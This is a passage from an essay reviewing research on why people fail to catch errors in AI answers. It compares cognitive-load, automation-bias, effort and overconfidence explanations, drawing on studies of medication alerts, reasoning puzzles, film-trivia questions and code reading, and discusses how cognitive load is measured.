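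The result is firmer for the weaker students. The number scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class mark, fell from 20 to 9 in the second half and rose from 6 to 16 in the first. That is a drop of 24.7 percentage points relative to the first half, and it remained about 20 points or more when Dang and Nguyen removed up to eight of the lowest scorers. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

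Dang and Nguyen attribute this to a "judgement burden", the expertise and effort a student needs to tell good AI output from bad before learning from it. Weaker students have less of this expertise, so they should gain most when a tutor checks the output for them. But the study had no group with unchecked materials. The extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students just as much without the tutor's check, and some students may have moved revision time from the first half to the second. The exam also measured what students had learned rather than how many errors they would have caught.

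The study can't separate overload from missing knowledge either, because the tutor helped with both. Dang and Nguyen count checking as extraneous load, since it takes up working memory without helping students understand the concept. Some of the 36 students who gave feedback described it similarly, including one who said he could "focus on understanding rather than fact-checking". But the tutor also knew economics, and could see whether an example suited the course or a quiz answer was justified.

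Part of the tutor's work needed less expertise. NotebookLM worked from the course documents, so the tutor could compare each definition with the lecture slides, and a student with the slides could have done some of this herself. A useful follow-up study would give one group unchecked materials with the relevant slides as a kind of fact sheet, and give another group the materials the tutor had checked.

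Generating and checking a week's materials took only about half an hour, which adds up to 2.5 hours over the five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student. The students' trust depended on the tutor, and one said in an interview that he trusted the tutor but not an AI. This is close to what Hardwig recommends, since the students had good reasons to believe that somebody competent had checked the materials. Dang and Nguyen warn that the label could stay on the materials after the checking had become careless, and students who had relaxed because of it would then be less likely to notice the errors.

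## Checking too little rather than being overloaded

Students who relax because a tutor has vouched for the material stop checking it. They aren't overloaded, and their load is probably lower than if they had kept checking. The same may be true of many people who accept wrong AI answers. On this account, non-experts miss errors because they put little effort into looking for them, even though they have working memory to spare.

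Researchers in aviation and process control studied this kind of failure long before chatbots existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice, such as following a satnav the wrong way down a one-way street. They also make errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system gave no warning, such as overlooking a misspelling that the spellchecker didn't underline.

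Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Expertise helped a great deal, as cognitive load theory would predict, but a lack of schemas can't be the whole explanation if people with many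 years of practice make mistakes more than half the time when the suggestion is wrong.

Overload could still be part of the reason people check too little. In their systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined 40 papers, six of them from health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the system's output in each task. They found automation bias even when people had only one task to do, typically one that involved diagnosis and was complex to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias appears to depend on cognitive load and suggested that efforts to reduce it might focus on reducing load.

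The studies compared here differed in many other ways, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The pattern could also arise because people don't try to check answers that are hard to verify, rather than because they try and are overwhelmed. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe overload as a major cause of the bias, and also discuss the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people generally avoid mental effort when they can.

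### An experiment with medication alerts

Lyell, Coiera and others then tested whether load was responsible. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), they asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. The students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest.

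For some patients, the system gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. For others, it gave no alert about that medicine and a false alert about a safe one. For the rest, the students knew that the alerts were switched off. The students could always open a standard drug reference with the information they needed. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double check.

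They also varied how much the students had to consider. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information in all, while complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information, any of which might conflict with another. This is close to varying element interactivity.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, simple cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
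| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, complex cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, simple cases | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out the safe medicine, complex cases | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Students made many more errors when the alerts were wrong. With no help, they missed a little under half of the dangerous medicines, and when the system failed to warn them, they missed more than three-quarters. The complexity of the case made almost no difference to this effect. Students made slightly fewer errors in the complex cases when the alerts were wrong, but the difference could easily have been chance. In a third set of cases, the researchers interrupted students with a dose calculation that required them to remember three numbers, and this made no clear difference either.

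The extra complexity raised cognitive load, but the bias stayed about the same. Students with no alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in the complex cases as in the simpler ones, so Lyell and colleagues raise the possibility that the complex cases may not have been harder. But in a second analysis, published in 2018, they reported that students found the complex cases significantly more demanding.

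The 2018 analysis also compared students who made errors with those who didn't. If overload caused the errors, the students who made them should have had higher load. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) summarises the finding that students who made omission errors had significantly lower load than those who made none. For commission errors, there was no difference in load.

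This is the most direct evidence against overload in the literature on automation bias, but low load might be a result of missing the error as well as a sign of checking too little. A student who notices that a medicine conflicts with a patient's kidney disease has to think about how serious the conflict is and what to do, while a student who misses it has no such extra work. The same problem applies to Beege and colleagues' study of novice programmers, whose load didn't rise when the code contained semantic errors.

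The 2019 paper is useful here because it reports when students opened the drug reference, and for how long, before they decided. Among students who opened it, those with no alerts spent 34% of their time reading it, compared with 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% when they were correct. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine had spent less of their time on the reference than those who avoided it (24.7% against 28.4%). This gap is small, and nobody assigned students to read more or less, so more careful students may have both read more and prescribed more safely. Still, the alerts reduced checking, and the researchers controlled which alerts students saw.

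Of the students who opened the reference page for a safe medicine that the system had wrongly flagged, 45.9% left the medicine out, even though the page contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and suggest that people who rely on a system think less about what they read. The time someone spends checking is therefore an imperfect measure of how much checking they do.

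Complexity did affect the share of time students spent on the reference, which was 33.6% in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. Complex cases took about twice as long, so students spent roughly a minute reading the reference in both, although in complex cases they had eight medicines to check instead of three. They seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of effort to give, and spread it more thinly when there was more to check. But they were no less likely to open the relevant page in complex cases.

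### When checking seems worth the effort

If people check too little, one explanation is that checking often doesn't seem worth it. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues set out a cost-benefit account of this kind, in which people check an AI system's answer when checking is cheap or the stakes are high, and otherwise accept it. A simple way to write the idea down is that somebody checks when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance of finding the error × cost of missing it > effort of checking

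Suppose a freelancer asks an AI system to work out her tax. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake, that she would find it half the time, and that it would cost her $2,000. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $100 to her, so she should be willing to spend a few hours on it. The value falls to $10 if the mistake would cost only $200, if she thinks the chance of a mistake is 1%, or if she knows so little about tax that she would find only one mistake in 20. People rarely do this arithmetic, but they may respond to the same considerations.

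If people miss errors because they check too little, non-experts should miss more than experts even when nothing overloads them. A check takes non-experts longer and is less likely to succeed, so they have less reason to start one. The argument from cognitive load makes the same broad prediction for a different reason. However, the checking explanation also predicts that raising the stakes will help people catch errors, which the cognitive load argument does not, because money can't increase working memory capacity.

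### Wrong answers to short puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this on 1,372 people using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Anybody can check a proposed answer with two additions, though working out the answer takes some thought.

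In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers the chatbot was set to give increased.

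Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning for herself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

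The term "surrender" implies more than Shaw and Nave measured. They counted a trial as surrender whenever a participant consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, but they didn't observe how much the participant thought before answering. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants would have given them without consulting it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better guide to the harm the chatbot did than the 79.8% figure.

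In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the deadline cut their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (74.6% without a deadline and 72.3% with one). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three of their experiments, the deadline mainly affected people who had rejected a wrong answer. Fewer of them went on to find the right one, and more gave a different wrong answer or, presumably, ran out of time. The deadline thus seems to have hurt people's reasoning once they had decided to reason, and to have had much less effect on whether they accepted the chatbot's answers.

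In the last experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers. Overload doesn't easily explain this difference, because the puzzles were the same for both groups, and many people who would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer must have been able to reject it.

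Even so, the paid group followed well over half of the wrong answers. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, nobody can tell which one helped. Money increases what people lose by missing an error, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes errors, so the two affect different parts of the decision about whether checking is worth the effort.

In the pooled data, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to. Both findings fit an explanation based on effort and confidence. But people who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were also less likely to follow wrong answers. Fluid intelligence is closely related to working-memory capacity, so capacity may have played some part even with puzzles this short.

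### When an answer removes the doubt

People can also fail to check an answer because they see no reason to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, separated this from effort more clearly than most studies do. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used almost always did. Participants could leave any question unanswered.

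A colour is one item, so it puts almost no load on working memory. Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the result either, because people without the AI system mostly lacked the knowledge too, and many of them admitted it. In the first experiment, those without it declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI system. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

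Three further experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, second study | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, third study | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, fourth study | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
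| Answered correctly, second study | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Answered correctly, third study | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answered correctly, fourth study | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In the fourth study, the AI system's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it, and the results were much the same. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to seek help. Since people got fewer questions right with the AI system than without it, some must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed.

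Marcoccia and colleagues found that people relied on the AI system less when money was at stake, and conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their capacity to do so. This is correct but incomplete, because money moved the share of declined answers by only a few percentage points. Participants' confidence may explain why the effect was small. In the second study, participants with both money at stake and access to the AI system rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those with only money at stake.

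If we read those ratings as probabilities, somebody who is 73.5% sure should answer, because she expects to gain 4.7 cents. Participants actually lost about 6.4 cents per question, since 17% of their responses were right and about 81% were wrong. They overestimated how likely they were to be right, so from their own point of view they weren't being lazy. A larger reward would give someone that overconfident little reason to change her answer.

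Marcoccia and colleagues measured the step before checking, when a person decides whether to doubt an answer. They didn't record whether people looked anything up, and nobody could have checked the answers in these experiments by reasoning about them. The experiments also don't show how people would behave with an AI system that is usually right.

An AI answer may inspire confidence partly because it reads well. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "fluency". In ordinary life, fluency is a reasonable clue to truth, because statements a person has met often are easier to take in and more likely to be true than ones she has never met. But clear sentences and a confident tone also increase fluency, and they have no such connection with truth. A reader who can't tell where the fluency comes from may mistake a well-written answer for a good one. The mathematics student who accepted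 a flawed proof because it was the easiest to understand may have made this mistake.

This complicates attempts to help checkers by reducing their load. Cognitive load theorists recommend clear layout and plain wording because these reduce extraneous load. That is good advice for teaching something true, but the same changes might make a wrong answer easier to believe as well as easier to check.

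It is still uncertain how much an answer's fluency contributes to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the clinical studies it covers didn't test this directly. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave compared fluent wrong answers with clumsy ones. Marcoccia and colleagues list fluency as one of three possible mechanisms, along with people's general trust in AI systems and the possibility that having an answer at hand makes committing to one seem easier.

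### Can the two accounts be joined?

Overload and low effort can be compatible explanations, because expecting a high load can lead someone not to check. A person who opens a forty-line calculation may expect following it to be exhausting and decide not to start, so her actual load stays low. When she weighs the effort of checking against its likely benefit, a higher expected load increases the effort and, for a non-expert, also lowers the chance of finding the error.

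People do manage their load by dropping or simplifying parts of a task. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, a review of how examiners judge medical trainees, describes an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which experienced examiners rated videos of trainees with patients. Some also had to rate the actors who played the patients. The extra task made no difference to the quality of their main ratings, but participants mentioned that they had blocked it out. In interviews, examiners described setting priorities and simplifying the task to keep it manageable. Dropping the less important task is a sensible choice for an examiner, but a checker who skips the comparison between line 3 and line 30 of a solution may not know what she has missed.

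Combining the accounts would reconcile Lyell and Coiera's review with the experiment that followed. If difficulty puts people off checking, the bias could be more common where answers are hard to verify, as they found in the review, and the people who make errors could still have low load, as in the experiment. But then students should have opened the crucial page less often in the complex cases, and they didn't. Perhaps even the simple cases seemed like enough trouble to deter the students who would have been deterred by the complex ones.

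The combined account may also explain too much. Researchers could attribute a missed error to overload if the checker's load was high, and to avoiding overload if it was low. To be testable, the account needs a measure of expected load that doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers could ask people beforehand how demanding they expect a check to be, or tell half of them that a moderately hard solution is very hard to follow. If expected load matters, that half should check less than the others, even though everyone sees the same solution.

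Cognitive load theory in its original form doesn't do much to explain why people check too little, because it isn't a theory of motivation. Sweller's account begins with a student who is already trying to solve a problem and explains how the effort affects her. A supporter could reply that it's reasonable for the theory to explain only how demanding a check would be, and to leave a different theory to explain whether someone bothers. But if most people who accept wrong AI answers never start checking, that other theory is needed to explain most of these cases.

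Telling the explanations apart matters because they call for different remedies. An overloaded checker tries to check the answer but fails. A checker who avoids the effort knows she hasn't checked it properly. One with misplaced confidence thinks the answer is right, so she sees no need to check it.

| | Overload | Avoidance | Misplaced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort put into checking | High | Low | Low |
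| Confidence that the answer is right | Often low | Middling | High |
| Effect of higher stakes | Small | Large | Small |
| Effect of learning that this AI system is often wrong | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Effect of smaller steps | Large | Moderate, because checking is cheaper | Small |

These predictions describe clear cases, and a real person may be a mixture. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants look most like the last column, since they were highly confident and responded little to money. Shaw and Nave's participants could fit either of the last two columns. Placing them would require repeating the experiment with four groups that receive money, feedback, both or neither. If money alone produced most of the effect, people had been avoiding effort, and if feedback alone did, they had been too sure of the chatbot.

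Such an experiment would also need separate measures of effort, confidence and load, because a checker who avoided the work, one who saw no reason to do it, and an expert who found the error at once could all show low load. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study, similarly treats students' trust in the task, the load they report and their checking as different outcomes. It measures checking partly by how long students look at the source evidence and how often they return to it.

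## Measuring the load of checking

To find out whether overload makes people miss errors in AI answers, researchers need to measure load while people check. For years, cognitive load theorists hardly tried to measure it. Sweller (2018), in *Measuring cognitive load*, recalls that in the 1980s he and his colleagues predicted that one way of teaching would work better than another, ran the experiment, and attributed the result to load if the prediction came true. He describes computer models as the only independent indicator of load at the time, though the second task in his 1988 experiment could count as another.

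### Ratings, reaction times and eyes

In 1992 Fred Paas introduced a rating scale that is still the most popular measure of cognitive load. A person picks one of nine points from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort", which takes a minute at most.

In *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) distinguish the load a task imposes from the effort a person puts into it. They imagine two mazes, one harder than the other. Most people will put more effort into the harder maze, but someone might dismiss it and try hard at the easier one. A low effort rating from a checker could therefore mean that the solution was easy to check or that she didn't try hard, so researchers also need a record of what she did.

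The NASA Task Load Index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. Researchers often average them, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a chatbot made a task more demanding but less frustrating, the average might not change.

No score on either questionnaire marks the point where overload begins. De Jong's critical review compares two studies that used seven-point scales. In one, the group that learned best rated its load at about 3, while in the other the group that learned worst rated its load at 2.5. Researchers have also varied the number of points and asked about difficulty instead of effort, which can lead to opposite conclusions. Most ask only at the end, so a brief overload at line 30 may not affect the rating much.

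Dual-task measures infer the load of a main task from how slowly or badly people do a simple second task, and they can track load as it changes. One standard version, the detection-response task, comes from research on drivers. As Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018) explain in *Detection-Response Task*, the driver feels a vibration, hears a sound or sees a light every 3 to 5 seconds and presses a button attached to her finger. A press counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal.

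The method is inexpensive and can yield hundreds of readings per person, but it can interfere with the main task. In a driving simulator, Stojmenova and Sodnik found that people accelerated less steadily when they also had to respond to signals. Someone checking a proof might likewise miss an error because the buzzing on her shoulder distracts her. Response times also depend on more than working memory. The international standard for the method defines cognitive load to include planning, making decisions, detecting errors and overcoming habits. A slower press therefore suggests that something is competing for a person's attention, but not that her working memory is full.

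Researchers can also use a second task to add load. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) gives the example of having people tap or hum a melody while they work. Adding load could show whether it causes checkers to miss errors, whereas measuring load can show only that load and missed errors are correlated.

Esmaeili Bijarsari complains that most researchers invent a new second task for each study and rarely validate it. She also cites research in which such tasks tracked progress well in novices but not in experts. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, add that a second task may be less of a burden for people with a large working memory. A study that compares the load of experts and non-experts would therefore also have to measure their working-memory capacity.

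Physiological measures don't depend on what people report. Paas and Van Merriënboer considered pupil size, brain signals and heart rate promising, and cited evidence that heart-rate variability in one frequency band falls as mental effort rises. De Jong was more cautious, since heart-rate variability may reflect time pressure or emotional strain, and pupil size becomes less sensitive to load as people age. Some brain scanners are also impractical for studying people at screens, and *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026) leaves out fMRI and MEG because the equipment is so bulky.

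In a study of doctors' ultrasound skills, Aldekhyl, Cavalcanti and Naismith found that the more often people shifted their gaze, the lower they rated their effort. Sweller was enthusiastic about this measure and suggests that experts take in each part of an image quickly and move on to the next. This fits Inglis and Alcock's finding that mathematicians moved their eyes between the lines of a proof more often than students did. But the mathematicians were probably comparing lines, which is part of checking. If researchers treat frequent gaze shifts as a sign of low load, they can't also use them as independent evidence of careful checking.

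### Reading code with a chatbot

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used the detection-response task to measure load while people read code with help from an AI system. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one program of each length, they could ask the chatbot Gemini anything on a second screen. Throughout, they responded to vibrations from a small motor on the shoulder or arm.

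After each program, the students had two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions about it. The code stayed on the screen, but the chatbot was no longer available. They then filled in the NASA questionnaire and answered a single question about how easy or difficult the task had been.

| | With chatbot | Without chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, whole experiment | 11.2% slower | baseline |
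| Reaction time while reading | 12.7% slower | baseline |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower | baseline |
| Vibrations answered in time | 93% | 97% |
| Average quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 | 3.23 |
| Perfect quiz scores | 50.0% | 58.3% |

White and colleagues found that responses took 11.2% longer with the chatbot, so a response that took 400 milliseconds without it would take about 445. They analysed reaction times on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where the chatbot added 0.1536, and 2 to the power 0.1536 is about 1.112. They left out responses from periods when students were typing, because typing can get in the way of pressing the button. Including those responses would have raised the increase to 13.5%.

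White and colleagues say the chatbot slows people down by giving them a second task. They still have to understand the code, but they also have to think of questions, read the replies and compare them with their own understanding. Some students described doing this, particularly for the more complex programs. About a quarter let the chatbot's explanations replace reading the code.

Neither the workload ratings nor the ease ratings differed significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.18 and p = 0.16). White and colleagues conclude that the students didn't notice the extra load. That may be right, but they had at most 120 ratings on each questionnaire, compared with 8,048 reaction times, so they could easily have missed a modest change in the ratings. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, and may have been thinking of the quiz as much as the reading. The paper's title refers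 to "feeling easier", but ratings that don't clearly change are no evidence that the work felt easier.

The slower responses during the quiz are harder to explain, because nobody was using a chatbot by then. White and colleagues suggest that using the chatbot had left students understanding the code less well, so answering questions took more effort. Some students may also have been reading parts of the code properly for the first time. The quiz scores show no sign of weaker understanding, but they were so close to the maximum that they might not have revealed it.

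Slower responses can also mean that a person has too little to do. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes a disagreement over why drivers responded more slowly when the car did part of the driving. Some researchers concluded that monitoring the automated system had increased the drivers' workload, while Biondi's team concluded from similar results that the drivers had become less engaged and vigilant. Reaction times alone can't settle such disagreements, so Biondi recommends combining them with other measures, such as ratings or brain signals.

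The students who let the chatbot replace their own reading were in some ways like drivers in a partly automated car. But too much load, rather than too little, still seems the more likely explanation for most of the group, since they had a few minutes to understand the code before a quiz, unlike drivers on a monotonous road. A useful check would be to compare how much the chatbot slowed students who tested its explanations against the code with how much it slowed students who relied on them. If both groups slowed equally, testing the explanations is probably not the main reason for the slowing.

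Even if the slowing reflects load, it may have little to do with checking. The students had to understand code that the researchers had written, with an AI chatbot explaining it. They did not have to judge whether an AI-written solution was correct, and the quiz did not measure whether they caught mistakes in the chatbot's explanations. Looking back and forth between two screens, reading more text or thinking of what to ask could have slowed them.

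The researchers could isolate checking by showing every participant the same written explanation beside the code. They could tell half of the participants that an expert had verified the explanation, and the other half that it might contain errors. Both groups would have the same text and layout, so any difference in reaction time would come from how people treated the explanation.

The results for programs of different lengths also suggest that checking was not the main source of the load. The chatbot slowed responses by 8.9% for the shortest programs, 15.2% for the medium ones and 9.5% for the longest. The figure for medium programs was higher because students without the chatbot responded unusually fast on them. If the extra load had come from relating the chatbot's claims to many parts of the code, it would probably have been larger for 70 lines than for 30. The load of operating the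 chatbot would depend less on length.

White and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on experience with Java (p = 0.83). But only one participant had less than a year of experience and only three had five years or more, so the study was very unlikely to detect a difference. It also included no professional programmers, so it did not test cognitive load theory's prediction that experts, who have more schemas, would have less trouble comparing an explanation with code.

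The experiment also doesn't show that anybody was overloaded. The students responded to 93% of the vibrations while using the chatbot and then answered about four in five questions correctly. They seem to have had enough capacity for all of their tasks, even if the chatbot took up some of it. Checkers would miss errors through overload only if the demand exceeded their capacity, and we can't tell from a rise of 11.2% how close the students were to that limit.

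### Load in conversations and interviews

Other research on AI uses cognitive load theory without measuring load. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that Americans had with ChatGPT or Gemini. They use the theory as a "theoretical lens" and state that they did not measure cognitive load directly. Instead, they looked for two signs of difficulty: people repeating or rewording a request, and people asking for clarification after apparently misunderstanding an answer.

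Longer answers weren't always associated with more difficulty. When answers were short, people repeated themselves less if the vocabulary was more varied, but this difference shrank as answers grew longer. Difficulty was less common when people were looking up a simple fact and more common when they wanted to learn something or compare options. Wang and colleagues propose that an answer has a "conversational complexity budget", so one demanding feature may be manageable alone but not combined with another.

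This resembles the idea that loads add up, but it is weak evidence about checking. Someone who accepts a wrong answer about a mortgage without doubting it won't reword her question or ask for clarification, so her conversation will look easy. Someone who suspects an error may ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes, so repeated requests can be a sign of good checking. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them afterwards.

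For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 software professionals at a large Danish software company a year after it began adopting AI. Seven of the ten software engineers described an increase in cognitive load. One said that AI made the job harder because "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". Another thought the work "would be a lot faster" if the engineers weren't responsible for the code.

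Some of this extra load came from having more to do. The engineer who checked line by line also said that people feel they need to do more because AI lets them. Nobody measured how demanding it was to check a given piece of code, and Alami and colleagues make no causal claim. They use "cognitive load" for work that people feel takes more mental effort than they can comfortably sustain. Someone could feel this way after reviewing simple code all day, without ever having too many interacting elements in mind at once.

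None of the three testers, whose job was already to evaluate software, reported a higher load. That would fit the idea that practice makes checking less demanding, but with three people it could easily be chance. The engineers' accounts don't contradict the flat ratings from White and colleagues' students. The engineers were responsible for code that their company would release, while the students only had a quiz to take. Responsibility could lead people to check more, and so notice how much effort checking takes.

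### Can anyone measure the kinds of load separately?

Even some researchers who work with cognitive load theory have criticized how the field measures load. In *Contemporary cognitive load theory research*, Kirschner, Ayres and Chandler (2011) sorted the issues raised by 16 papers into "the good", "the bad" and "the ugly". They put unexplained and conflicting results under "the bad" and measurement under "the ugly".

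Paas's scale and dual-task measures show only total load, which could be mostly intrinsic or mostly extraneous. Some researchers have therefore asked about each kind separately. In one study that de Jong describes, students rated how difficult the content was, to measure intrinsic load; how difficult it was to learn with the material, to measure extraneous load; and how much they had concentrated, to measure germane load. De Jong found the results of such questionnaires inconsistent and doubted that students could tell the kinds apart.

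Sweller accepts that learners may not always be able to tell whether load comes from the material itself or from how it is presented. If a diagram and its explanation are on different pages, students may not realise that putting them together would make the material easier, so they blame the subject. Similarly, a layperson struggling with an AI-generated proof has seen only one version of it, so she can't tell whether a better-written one would be easy to follow. Asking her which kind of load she experienced is therefore a poor way to decide whether AI systems need to lay out proofs more clearly or their users need more knowledge.

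Defenders of the theory can reply that an experiment needn't measure the kinds of load separately if it changes only one of them. For instance, two groups could check the same AI solution, one with definitions beside the formulae and the other with them on a separate page. The mathematics is the same, so any difference in load should be extraneous. This works if the researchers write both versions in advance. If they ask an AI system for a "simpler explanation", it may skip steps or choose another method, which may also change the intrinsic load.

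The reply works well for experiments on layout, but it is less helpful for explaining why somebody missed an error in an ordinary AI answer. In that case there is no second version to compare, so there is nothing to show how much of the load came from how the answer was presented.

### Can the theory explain any result?

De Jong's most serious objection was that the three kinds of load made the theory hard or impossible to prove wrong. When load rose, researchers could call the extra load germane if students learned more and extraneous if they learned less. Some even explained unchanged effort ratings by suggesting that a rise in one kind of load had cancelled out a fall in another.

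Sweller partly addressed this when he stopped treating germane load as a separate kind of load. He has since explained that the idea had seemed plausible but did not come from data, and that it never led to a teaching method of its own. The revised theory makes a clearer prediction about checking: if two AI answers have the same content, the one with the higher extraneous load should be harder to check.

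But the theory can still explain opposite results. Sweller writes that its predictions are unlikely to hold unless the material imposes a high load. Suppose researchers number the steps in AI solutions to help people find errors. If people find more errors, a theorist can say that the numbering reduced extraneous load. If they find no more, the solutions may have been too simple to fill working memory. If they find fewer, the numbering may have been redundant and added to the load. Each explanation is reasonable, but researchers who choose one after seeing the result haven't tested the theory.

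Sweller defends revising the theory after failures, and the history of worked examples partly supports him. Worked examples helped students with algebra, but for several years he and his colleagues could not get them to help with geometry. They eventually noticed that the geometry examples had a diagram with a list of statements underneath, so a student who read "angle ABC" had to remember the statement while searching the diagram for the angle. When the researchers put the statements next to the angles, the examples began to help.

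The new explanation was more than an excuse for the failure, because it led to a new prediction that could have been wrong. Theorists revised the theory again when joining text and diagrams did not help students learn how blood flows through the heart. The diagram was already clear by itself, and removing the text worked better. But these revisions give theorists more reasons to offer when a prediction fails. Anyone who applies the theory to AI answers should therefore specify beforehand which of these conditions hold, such as whether the text and diagram each make sense alone.

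### Overload as a name for failure

According to de Jong, many researchers inferred load from low test scores instead of measuring it. The same reasoning would be circular if applied to the checking of AI answers. If a man missed a mistake in an AI system's tax calculation, a researcher would conclude from this that the calculation had overloaded him, and then use the overload to explain why he missed the mistake. But he might have missed it because he didn't know the tax rate or stopped reading after the first line.

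Researchers have had effort ratings since 1992 and now have better reaction-time measures. These measures compare one condition with another, but the theory is about exceeding a limit. Both groups in an experiment might be overloaded, or neither might be. To know whether a task overloads a particular person, researchers need some idea of both the task's demand and her capacity, and de Jong found that studies of cognitive load hardly ever measured working-memory capacity.

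Counting interacting elements beforehand would avoid circular reasoning, because the count doesn't depend on whether anyone fails. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the count is only an estimate, but even a rough prediction can be tested.

### What to settle in advance

A fair test of overload could measure the load a solution imposes in one group of people and the number of missed errors in another. Researchers would choose AI solutions of varying complexity and prepare a correct version of each, a version with a local error, and a version with a non-local error. They would estimate the number of interacting elements in each solution. They would also test every participant's working-memory capacity and knowledge of the relevant facts, and form two groups with similar scores.

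The first group would check only correct versions while responding to vibrations. Finding an error therefore couldn't raise their load, a problem that complicates Lyell and colleagues' results on medication alerts. The second group would check a mix of correct and incorrect versions without the vibrations, so measuring load couldn't cause them to miss errors. If overload makes people miss non-local errors, the second group should miss more of them in the solutions that slowed the first group most. This pattern should be much weaker for local errors.

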